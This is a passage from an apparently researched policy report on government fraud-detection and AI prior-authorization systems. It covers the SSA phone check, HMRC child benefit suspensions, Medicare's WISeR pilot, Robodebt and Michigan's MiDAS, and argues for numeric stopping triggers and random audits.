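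The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Stopping after 1,600 applications kept the damage small, but applicants went back to a process that the city had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

### Three other systems

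Two British departments and an American agency also withdrew or changed systems after trying them. The technology differed, and only one of the three cases clearly involved AI.

| System | Technology | What the agency ended |
|---|---|---|
| DWP's prototypes | AI, including generative AI | The prototypes; at least one had a successor |
| US Social Security's telephone check | An algorithm that looks for unusual patterns; it is unclear whether this was AI | A three-day hold on claims, but not the check |
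| The UK tax authority's child benefit checks | Data matching, with staff making the decisions | New enquiries, for about four months |

### DWP's prototypes

The Independent reported that DWP had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes. One, Aigent, summarised evidence for decision letters about personal independence payment, a disability benefit. Another, A-cubed, helped jobcentre staff find guidance on Universal Credit.

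A-cubed apparently hadn't failed, although the word "dropped" suggests that these tools had. In *Department for Work and Pensions*, the minister Western (2024) told Parliament that the department had completed the A-cubed trial successfully, used its lessons to build a successor called DWP Ask, and discontinued the prototype, as is standard practice. He didn't give an accuracy figure or say what result counted as success. DWP said in a procurement notice that it plans to roll out AI tools once it is confident that they meet "the necessary technical and business criteria".

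It is normal for many prototypes to end this way, and a department that kept every one would be wasting money. But the same word covers a tool that passed its test and one that left out medical evidence. DWP could avoid this confusion by publishing a few lines when each prototype ends, stating the question it was testing, the pass mark, the result and the name of any successor. This matters more for Aigent than for A-cubed, because an omission from a summary could affect the explanation a disabled person receives for a decision.

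### Social Security's telephone check

In March 2025, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) announced that people could no longer claim benefits by telephone. White House officials and members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had made false or misleading statements about fraud on the phone lines. About a week later, the agency limited the ban to retirement, survivor and family benefit claims. From 14 April it accepted all telephone claims but ran a fraud check on them.

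The Social Security Administration (2025) described the check as an analysis of "patterns and anomalies within a person’s account". That description could fit a machine-learning model or a set of hand-written rules. Anyone the check flagged would have to prove their identity in person. *Social Security Unveils New Anti-Fraud Controls* (Nawrocki, 2025) reports that the agency expected to flag about 70,000 of 4.5 million telephone claims a year, or 1.6%.

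*DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) reported early results from an internal May document obtained by the trade publication Nextgov/FCW. The check had flagged less than 1% of more than 110,000 claims. Two claims had a high probability of fraud, but neither was confirmed. Retirement claims took 25% longer to process, and the document described a "degradation of public service".

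Much of the damage came from SSA holding claims for three days to run the check, including claims that the algorithm would never flag. DWP delays only the Universal Credit advance requests that its model flags or selects at random. SSA could probably have learned how little fraud the check found by running it in the background for a month while paying claims as usual.

The check found almost nothing, which could mean that telephone fraud is rare or that the algorithm missed it. Only an audit of a sample of unflagged claims could show which. Either way, the hold was hard to justify because it delayed a very large number of claims to find so little fraud.

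Leland Dudek, the agency's former acting commissioner, replied that SSA had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days. His figure covered all direct deposit transactions, by phone and online, while the internal document covered only telephone claims. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports the agency's explanation that its tools had flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers. In each case, someone had asked by phone to change bank details and failed a security measure. SSA estimated savings of $19.9 million and pointed out that up to 72% of people with flagged transactions hadn't tried again.

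The agency took people's failure to try again as a strong sign that many attempts weren't legitimate. It may be right, but an elderly person who can't pass an online security step and lives two hours from an office would also appear in the data as someone who didn't try again. Contacting a random sample of a few hundred of these people, using details already on file, would show how many were fraudsters. Until then, the agency shouldn't count every abandoned request as money saved.

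SSA dropped the three-day hold in May, about a month after introducing it, and said it would refine the algorithm to flag only the most suspicious claims. This ended the most harmful part of the process but kept the software, which wouldn't have been possible under a rule that allowed only one action, such as switching the system off. A better rule could have required SSA to lift the hold if the check confirmed fewer than one fraud per 1,000 delayed claims in its first two weeks.

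### Child benefit and the missing payroll check

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. In 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC began comparing its records with Home Office data on air passengers to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC told the auditors that it didn't automate decisions to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims. The matching followed a fixed rule, with no sign of a model that learned from past cases.

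The travel data had known gaps. It recorded people who booked a flight but didn't board, and missed the return of those who flew out and came home by ferry. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll records before contacting anyone, and removed claimants who were evidently still working in Britain. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining claimants and asked them to prove they lived in the UK.

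HMRC removed the upfront payroll check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area also grew to 14 pages with more than 70 questions. The travel data covered five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

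Ministers gave different explanations for the removal of the payroll check. An answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* described the check as "inadvertently omitted", while Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, told MPs that HMRC had removed it at an operational level to streamline the process. The auditors reported that staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025, which supports Tomlinson's explanation.

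By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It later ran a simplified payroll check on them. These were the results as of April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527, before any suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
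| Still open | 0 | 628 |

The missing payroll check explains only part of the harm. Of the 14,156 eligible claimants whose payments HMRC suspended in the rollout, the check cleared 5,327, or 38%. The other 8,829 would probably have lost payments even if HMRC had run the check first, mainly because it suspended payments before asking any questions, as it had in the pilot.

The pilot's results should have raised concern about this. HMRC had suspended payments to 3,656 people, and 1,411 of them, or 39%, were eligible. But HMRC judged the pilot mainly by how much fraud and error it found and how much money it saved, and by those measures the pilot did very well. HMRC estimated a return of £14 for every £1 spent, against the £3 the government usually expects. A limit on the share of suspended people who were eligible, set at 20% for example, would have made HMRC change the process before expanding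 it.

A breakdown by place would also have helped. Many people in Northern Ireland fly out from Belfast and come home through Dublin and over the land border, so the data showed them leaving and never returning. HMRC's chief executive reported in a September 2026 letter that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland, or 90%, were eligible (Marks, 2026). If Northern Ireland had the same share of enquiries in the pilot, it would have had about 125 enquiries, enough to reveal a problem that large.

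### When HMRC could have stopped

The auditors' weekly figures let us test a trigger against what happened. HMRC did not measure claimants' experience directly, but it counted their phone calls.

| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 1,438 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12% |
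| 13 October | 4,599 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 16% |

If HMRC had agreed to stop opening enquiries once calls exceeded 10% of open cases for two weeks in a row, it would have stopped after the week of 6 October. It opened another 10,582 enquiries after that, all but about 370 with an immediate suspension. The right limit is easy to pick in hindsight, and a rise in calls can be harmless, since people often ring when they receive a letter. Still, a short halt to read some of the files would have caused HMRC little difficulty. HMRC opened the most enquiries in the week after it had become aware of the problem.

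HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone and reinstated thousands of payments automatically. By April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, though it had wrongly suspended more than 14,000 claims. This low figure is a poor measure of harm because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, but HMRC presented it as reassuring.

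The outcome data available in November would have made a bad trigger for ending the scheme. According to Marks, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of that month had proved ineligible, but the figure was 41% by February and 39% by late July. Eligible people had a strong reason to respond quickly, and HMRC closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February. A rule that ended the scheme if fewer than 20% of closed cases were ineligible would have ended it in November.

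Recording errors made the early figures worse. HMRC said it had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants, or 71%, by the end of December, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) reports that HMRC later found mistakes in this data, and Marks's corrected table shows about 12,800 people confirmed as eligible by the end of December.

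Even the final 39% may be too high. HMRC ends payments to people who don't reply, so the ineligible group could include eligible claimants who had moved house, couldn't gather the documents or gave up on the form. HMRC's count of ineligible claimants fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in late July, as it reconsidered some decisions at claimants' request. Tracing a random sample of people who never replied would show how many others were eligible.

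The scheme restarted in March 2026 at 50 new enquiries a week, with a separate team checking every case. HMRC restored the upfront payroll check, added sea and rail data, and excluded Northern Ireland claimants travelling to Ireland. It also gave people at least a month to reply before suspending payments, which probably protects eligible claimants more than any other change. HMRC said it would use the scheme's performance during this period to decide whether to expand it, but the auditors' account includes no numerical target.

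By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and moved the scheme back to normal operation. Almost half of the cases it had closed were ineligible, which Marks cites as evidence that the scheme still finds many ineligible claims. But HMRC had closed only about 650 of the new enquiries, or 16%, and its own figures from the previous autumn show that such an early rate can change considerably. Marks also expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024.

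## A pilot under way: AI prior authorization in Medicare

On 1 January 2026, the US government began requiring advance approval for certain Medicare treatments in six states. Technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. The pilot is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, and is due to run until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, can remove a company that performs badly. A federal law also requires the government to end or change the whole pilot unless it expects good results.

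### What needs approval, and who decides

WISeR applies to traditional Medicare, the government-run plan that covers about half of the 67 million people on Medicare, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. The rest have private Medicare Advantage plans, which routinely require prior authorization, while traditional Medicare rarely did. Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements* reports that in 2023 prior authorization in traditional Medicare applied to less than 1% of spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care.

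The six states are Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The treatments include epidural steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, fusion of neck bones, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS looked for treatments that are usually elective, have published coverage rules, and are open to waste or fraud. It announced 15 groups of services and delayed two in April, according to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026).

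Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), a clinic can ask for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The clinic can resubmit a refused request as often as it likes and discuss it with a reviewing clinician. Contractors should normally answer within three days, or two if urgent.

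A clinic can't appeal the refusal itself. It has to warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, provide the treatment anyway, submit a claim and appeal once Medicare denies it. Many clinics won't take that risk, so WISeR's overturn rate will probably be an even poorer guide to wrongful refusals than the rate in Medicare Advantage.

CMS has serious reasons for running this pilot. It cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of all US health spending, and another that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. The second estimate is more relevant, and it amounts to well under 1% of Medicare's annual spending. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients. Medicare already required approval for a few outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery, and half-yearly spending on five of them fell by about a third between late 2019 and late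 2023, from $51 million to $35 million.

That evidence suggests that prior authorization reduces spending on the treatments it covers. It doesn't show that AI can review requests well, and CMS describes the evidence on the technology as "nascent".

### How contractors earn money from refusals

CMS pays each contractor a percentage of the spending its reviews avert. To calculate that spending, CMS multiplies the number of requests that never led to a paid claim by the average past payment for the requested treatment. It then discounts the result because Medicare's regional claims processors would have denied some of those claims anyway. If they used to deny 3%, CMS reduces the savings by 3%.

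Suppose a contractor refuses 1,000 requests for a treatment that costs $2,000, and none of them later succeeds. With the 3% discount, the savings are $1.94 million. If the contractor's share is 20%, the contractor earns $388,000.

Several rules limit contractors' incentive to refuse requests. A contractor earns only one payment for the same patient, treatment and clinic in any 120 days, however many times it refuses. It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, and it pays for reviewing resubmissions. CMS also adjusts payments each year for quality, using processing times, audits of decisions, and surveys of clinics and patients.

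However, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Cohen wrote the report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot.

In the example, a 10% cut would cost the contractor $38,800. But if careless reviews also led it to refuse another 150 patients, none of whom resubmitted or appealed, its payment before the cut would rise to $446,200. After the cut it would receive $401,580, or $13,580 more than a careful contractor. With a 10% cut, a careless contractor earns more than a careful one once carelessness adds more than about 11% to the refusals that stand. With a 5% cut, the threshold is about 5%.

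This doesn't prove that any contractor refuses requests in order to earn more. A company that did so could lose its place in the pilot, which would cost it far more than 10%. But under the payment formula, every refusal that stands counts as a saving, including wrongful ones that nobody challenged. CMS could fix this by auditing a random sample of refusals and reducing the payment in proportion to the share that were wrong. If 13% were wrong, as federal inspectors found in Medicare Advantage, the contractor would lose at least 13% of its fee.

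### Removing a contractor

If a contractor breaks the rules, CMS says it can educate the company, demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment, or remove it from the pilot. The choice depends on the type and severity of the problem and the company's record. CMS can also remove a contractor at any time for poor performance.

The list has no numeric limits. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* warns that contractors with "a high rate of inaccuracy" may have to leave the pilot, but doesn't define a high rate, much as M-25-21 doesn't define an appropriate level of performance. CMS did set a number for clinics, which it plans to exempt from the checks if at least 90% of their requests meet the rules. It could have held contractors to a similar standard, for example by suspending a company's power to refuse requests if audits found more than 10% of its refusals wrong for two quarters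 in a row.

If CMS removed a contractor, the pilot would continue, and CMS could either bring in another company for that state or go back to paying most claims there without a review. The regional claims processors still pay the claims, and GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fewer than 1% of Medicare claims went through manual review, so CMS could probably return to paying without review within days.

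The pilot could also fail with no contractor at fault. All six could answer on time and apply the rules correctly, and patients who were denied an injection could still go on to have more expensive surgery. Correcting or removing contractors wouldn't solve that problem.

### The statutory test for ending the pilot

Section 1115A(b)(3)(B) of the Social Security Act applies to the pilot as a whole. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services "shall terminate or modify the design and implementation of a model" unless, once testing is under way, the Secretary finds that the model is expected to do one of the following:

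- improve the quality of care without increasing spending;
- "reduce spending under the applicable subchapter without reducing the quality of care";
- improve the quality of care and reduce spending.

The "applicable subchapter" here is Medicare. CMS's Chief Actuary must certify the spending part of the forecast. The Secretary may terminate a model "at any time after such testing has begun".

The most useful feature of this test is that the Secretary has to make a positive finding for the pilot to continue unchanged, so missing evidence counts against the pilot. Under most rules for public AI systems, the agency doesn't have to act until someone shows that a system is failing.

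The rest of the wording gives the government wide discretion. The Secretary only has to expect good results, and the statute sets no date for the finding. The Secretary can meet the requirement by modifying the pilot instead of ending it, and even a small change might qualify. CMS arguably modified the design in April when it delayed two groups of services. The Chief Actuary checks the spending forecast, but nobody outside the department has to certify the finding on quality.

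The statute is stricter about expansion. Before a pilot can be extended nationwide, the Secretary must take the evaluation into account and find that expansion "would not deny or limit the coverage or provision of benefits", and the Chief Actuary must certify that it won't increase net spending. WISeR could therefore run in six states until 2031 and still be ineligible for national use. Its opponents will argue that refusing treatment limits the provision of benefits. CMS answers that the pilot only enforces existing coverage rules.

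A deadline would make the statutory test much stronger. CMS signs contractors up for two three-year periods, the first ending in December 2028. CMS could commit to publishing the Secretary's finding, the actuary's certificate and the audit results six months before then, and to ending the pilot if any of them is missing.

### The first three months

Hanson's Newsweek report *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March 2026. EFF's lawsuit made the letters public in October.

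| Contractor | What CMS complained of | Contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey (6 February) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took "full responsibility"; had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio (20 February) | Online portal due on 5 January still not working after an extension to 5 February | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona (27 February) | No decision letters sent to clinics or patients | Joined about a month late; the faults were technical and didn't affect clinical review; met deadlines as of 28 February |
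| Virtix, Washington (17 March) | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denial that raised questions | None in the release |

CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payments if it missed the deadlines. EFF names Virtix as the company that had to submit such a plan, so CMS may have demanded more than one. Hanson reports no case in which CMS withheld money or removed anyone.

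The letters show that CMS was monitoring its contractors but could be slow to react without a fixed limit. The oldest of Genzeon's 459 cases dated from about 14 January and was due an answer by the 17th. CMS's letter came 20 days later. A limit on the number of answers overdue at the end of each week could have triggered a response in January.

Other records describe longer waits, including a status report that mentions a request unanswered for 83 days. One case doesn't show how common such waits were, although EFF found that a significant number of requests missed the three-day limit. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals by the state's hospital association, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. The association's members lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients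 and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drove a total of ten hours to get one injection, because his clinic learned only on the day of his first visit that he needed approval.

Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These figures alone don't show whether the refusals were correct. CMS chose treatments with a reputation for overuse, so a high refusal rate might be appropriate. Clinics new to the process may also have left out documents and won approval later. Or the reviews may have been poor. Independent clinicians could check by reassessing a few hundred of the refused requests.

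The count allows a rough check on human review. Over about 60 working days, 20,000 refusals come to roughly 330 a day. If reading a patient's notes properly takes 15 minutes, the two companies needed about ten clinicians working full time on refusals, and CMS could ask how many they had.

Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care, but clinics did report harm. In feedback about Innovaccer, one clinic described patients in deep pain crying at the bedside while they waited for decisions about spinal procedures. People with bad experiences are more likely to fill in a feedback form, so such comments can't show how often this happened, but they are a good reason to look at the files.

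### Approving everything until the software works

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software would lack some functions and wasn't fully tested. The company blamed changing requirements and too little time for testing with clinics. Because CMS wouldn't delay the start, Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, a plan it called "the only path available".

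If an agency insists on launching unfinished software, approving requests by default is safest for patients because the software can't wrongly refuse them treatment. Medicare still pays for some unnecessary procedures, as it did the year before. The contractor earns nothing from approvals, so it has a reason to finish the software. Approvals are also provisional, so Medicare can still reject claims that break the rules.

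The plan helps only if the approval arrives. In March, clinics were still complaining of long waits in Ohio, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that comes with a decision. Default approval therefore has to work without the contractor's software. For instance, if a clinic had heard nothing after three days, it could treat the patient, and Medicare would handle the claim as if the contractor had approved the request. Under that rule, Genzeon's 459 overdue cases would have counted as approved.

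The main objection is that dishonest suppliers could exploit such a rule by flooding a slow contractor with bad requests. Skin substitutes are expensive, and CMS names them as an example of abuse. CMS could exclude treatments with a serious history of fraud from the rule and check a random sample of the other default approvals after payment.

Default approval also complicates the evaluation. If a state approves everything for its first few months, its results from those months show the effect of the paperwork without AI review. Evaluators need to know when each contractor's software began to influence decisions, and they should report Ohio separately.

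CMS could have avoided much of this by setting a condition for starting, such as requiring each state's contractor to answer 95% of test requests correctly and on time for two weeks before the state joined. Ohio would have started late, and the other states could have gone ahead.

### What happened to the use of care

In October 2026, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects, in the medical journal *JAMA*. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes how the researchers used a national database of electronic health records to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted treatments each month. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after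 it.

This design accounts for national trends. Suppose injections fell from 100 to 90 per 10,000 patients in the pilot states but rose from 100 to 106 elsewhere. Without the pilot, the six states would probably have reached 106 too, so the pilot's estimated effect is a fall of about 15%, not 10%.

| Treatment | First six months | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | 15% lower | 21% lower | 9% lower |
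| Other targeted services | About 20% lower | 21% lower | 18% lower |

The researchers also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. Use of those services didn't change significantly, so something else in the six states, such as a shortage of pain specialists, probably didn't cause the fall.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) states that the counts weren't restricted to Medicare patients, which contradicts the University of Minnesota's account. If Levin-Scherz is right, the true effect was larger. For example, if only half of the patients counted had traditional Medicare, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among them.

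The study is good evidence that the pilot reduced treatment, but it can't show whether patients needed the treatment they missed. Neprash calls this "the key question we can't yet answer". The researchers counted the treatments that patients received, so they can't tell why an injection didn't take place. A contractor may have refused it, the clinic may never have requested it, the patient may have chosen physiotherapy, or the request may still have been in a queue. If requests were delayed, some injections missing from the first quarter may have taken place in the second, which would make the early fall look too large and the later one too small.

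The study can't isolate the effect of AI either. The pilot states introduced prior authorization, AI review and payment from averted spending at once, and the other states had none of them. The same fall might have occurred if salaried nurses had reviewed every request by hand. To test the effect of AI, CMS would need some areas where staff apply the same coverage rules without it.

CMS plans to monitor later outcomes, such as prescriptions for painkillers, emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. Prescriptions are probably the most useful of these, because the usual harm from going without a back injection is pain, and a person can be in severe pain for months without going to hospital. An evaluation based mainly on admissions and deaths could therefore miss this harm. Asking a random sample of refused patients about their pain and mobility after three months would be a better test.

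### The same results under different criteria

Levin-Scherz, a physician, presents the fall in use as a reduction in low-value care, while accepting that some patients might benefit from the treatments. EFF concludes from the refusals and delays that the programme hurts patients. They judge the pilot by different standards, and CMS hasn't set a numeric standard of its own. The criteria below are illustrative.

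| Criterion | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use falls by at least 10% over six months | 15% for injections, about 20% for other services | Success |
| The fall is still at least 10% in the second quarter | 9% for injections, 18% for other services | Narrow failure for injections, success for the rest |
| Contractors answer 95% of requests within three days | Large backlogs in the first quarter | Almost certainly failed at first |
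| No more than 10% of refusals are wrong | Requires an audit of refusals | Unknown |
| Savings exceed contractors' fees, clinics' extra work and the cost of replacement treatment | Figures on use alone | Unknown |

The pilot's effect on injections shrank by more than half in three months. This also counts against the pilot for someone who wants savings, but someone worried about access will see doctors learning the rules and patients getting their injections again. Barnett, in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), wonders whether the extra work is worthwhile if it ends up changing little about who receives care.

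Limits on late answers and wrongful refusals, which harm patients, should apply from the first day. A futility limit based on savings could wait until 2028, because six months of data from a troubled launch are a poor guide to long-term results.

The audits wouldn't be a heavy burden. By auditing 150 refusals from each contractor per quarter, CMS would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 5% to 10% at any one of them. CMS would review 900 files a quarter in total, while two contractors alone produced more than 20,000 refusals in one quarter. CMS already plans to audit contractors' decisions for the quality score, so it would mainly need to choose the refusals at random and publish the results.

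### GAO's ruling and the votes in Congress

Under the Congressional Review Act, a federal agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then overturn it. CMS never sent Congress the notice that launched WISeR. Its parent department argued that the notice was guidance, that companies had volunteered to take part, and that Medicare's coverage rules hadn't changed.

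On 12 May 2026, GAO rejected these arguments. It found that doctors had little choice, since a contractor would review their requests or claims either way. It also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims from the regional processors to the contractors, and that the use of AI and the payment method could affect which claims Medicare approves. The notice was therefore a rule, and CMS should have submitted it. The ruling didn't suspend the pilot, and GAO didn't assess whether it was working.

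The ruling gave opponents a way to force a vote. On 20 May, Democrats introduced a resolution to repeal WISeR under a procedure that protects it from a filibuster, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking it up. The vote followed party lines, according to Olsen's *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026).

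Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. Either the next spending bill or the new Congress could end the pilot before CMS has evaluated it. Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers also asked CMS in June for comprehensive data on how well the pilot works.

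If the pilot continues, CMS may add more companies, regions and treatments. A planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possibilities. Patients can usually wait a few days for the treatments now in the pilot. A 23-day backlog like New Jersey's could do much more harm to a cancer patient, so CMS should require contractors to meet the three-day limit consistently for at least a year before it adds anything urgent.

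## Inquiries into systems that were stopped late

Amsterdam ended its welfare fraud pilot after about 1,600 applications. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands kept faulty systems running for much longer, and their agencies wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Courts, auditors and public inquiries have since established much of what officials in Australia and Michigan knew and when. Those dates make it possible to estimate how much sooner a written trigger would have stopped each system.

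### How Robodebt created debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earned each fortnight. From about July 2015, the Department of Human Services looked for past overpayments by dividing a person's yearly earnings from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights. It compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight and asked them to explain any gap. If they didn't, the department demanded repayment. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

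Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Their income for the year was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The comparison would wrongly show A$13,000 of undeclared earnings over the 13 fortnights on benefits. The calculation is reliable only for people whose pay stays the same all year.

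Robodebt used a fixed rule and no machine learning. The Federal Court of Australia approved a class-action settlement over it in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). According to the judgment, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and cutting later benefit payments.

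The government could have tested the rule on its own records. The Conversation describes an analysis for a later public inquiry that used departmental data going back to 2010–11. Recipients of Newstart and Youth Allowance made up 75% of the people affected, and only 20% to 40% of people on those payments had earnings while on them. For the rest, any wages from another part of the year would have produced a false discrepancy.

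The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to combine the A$1.763 billion of cancelled debts with settlements of A$112 million and A$548.5 million. Cancelling a debt that nobody owed isn't a loss, so the real cost is smaller. It consists of about A$660 million in settlements, plus the expense of running and then undoing the scheme. Ministers had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

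### Five years of warnings

The first known warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation. LSJ, an Australian legal journal, reports that there is no evidence this advice reached Human Services at the time. But by February 2015, Human Services was telling ministers that Social Services thought the law would have to change.

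The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee the next month didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the proposal. The investigators examined six people and found corrupt conduct by two.

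In January 2017, after heavy public criticism, Human Services paused the system. The department worked on problems that recipients had met during the rollout but kept the averaging. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The anti-corruption investigators later found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The scheme lasted 34 months beyond the start of 2017. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, wrote in a passage that the Federal Court of Australia quotes that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the start of that year.

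The department therefore did pause, but its condition for restarting did not depend on whether the debts were correct. It could instead have checked 100 debts against payslips and restarted only if ten or fewer were wrong. If one in five debts overall was wrong, the chance of passing that test would have been below 1%.

Tribunal members also rejected averaging in many appeals, but the department kept using it. An overturn rate is the wrong measure for rulings like these. A ruling that a claimant's payslip was misread affects one case, but a ruling that the method has no basis in law puts every debt calculated that way in doubt. After a single ruling of the second kind, an agency should either appeal or stop using the method.

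In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. In November, the month lawyers filed the class action, the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, attributes the end of the scheme to a Federal Court case. The legal advice and the litigation probably both contributed. No measurement of how many debts were wrong seems to have played any part.

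### MiDAS and the missing records

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency spent $47 million on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, the agency used it to make fraud findings without staff review, in cases dating back to 2007. The agency then imposed penalties of four times the disputed benefit, the highest in the country, and collected them from wages and tax refunds.

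Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, traces many of the errors to missing records. The agency lost some files when it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS also couldn't read some documents that claimants had posted or faxed. One landscaping worker had truthfully reported quitting his job, and the agency had already refused him benefits for that reason. MiDAS still produced a fraud finding against him, apparently without access to his report. The system seems to have applied programmed rules to the data it held, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it learned from past cases.

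The widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an early review. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), reviewers had by then checked 22,427 of 53,633 automated fraud findings and rejected 20,965. The state finished a larger review in August 2017, covering 62,784 cases in which the person had never appealed:

| How the agency first decided | Cases | Reversed |
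|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85%, or about 34,000 |
| Other cases, apparently with some staff involvement | 22,589 | about 44%, or 10,000 |
| All | 62,784 | 70%, or about 44,000 |

The first row and the case totals come from Michigan Public (2017), and the overall reversals from the Associated Press (2017). The middle row follows by subtraction. The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

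Staff involvement clearly helped, but more than two in five of the findings staff were involved in were still wrong. A caseworker who looked only at the records in MiDAS would have been missing the same documents as the software. For the same reason, auditors who re-decided cases using only MiDAS's files could easily have confirmed false findings, so they would have had to ask claimants and employers for the original documents.

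### What Michigan's judges saw

On 29 April 2014, a judge hearing the landscaper's appeal blamed the fraud finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency's representative conceded that there had been no fraud. In May, consultants working for the state reported that source documents for many transferred cases were "often no longer available". In July, another judge wrote that MiDAS couldn't read the information a claimant had supplied. In September, the consultants reported that the scanning software wasn't fully integrated with MiDAS.

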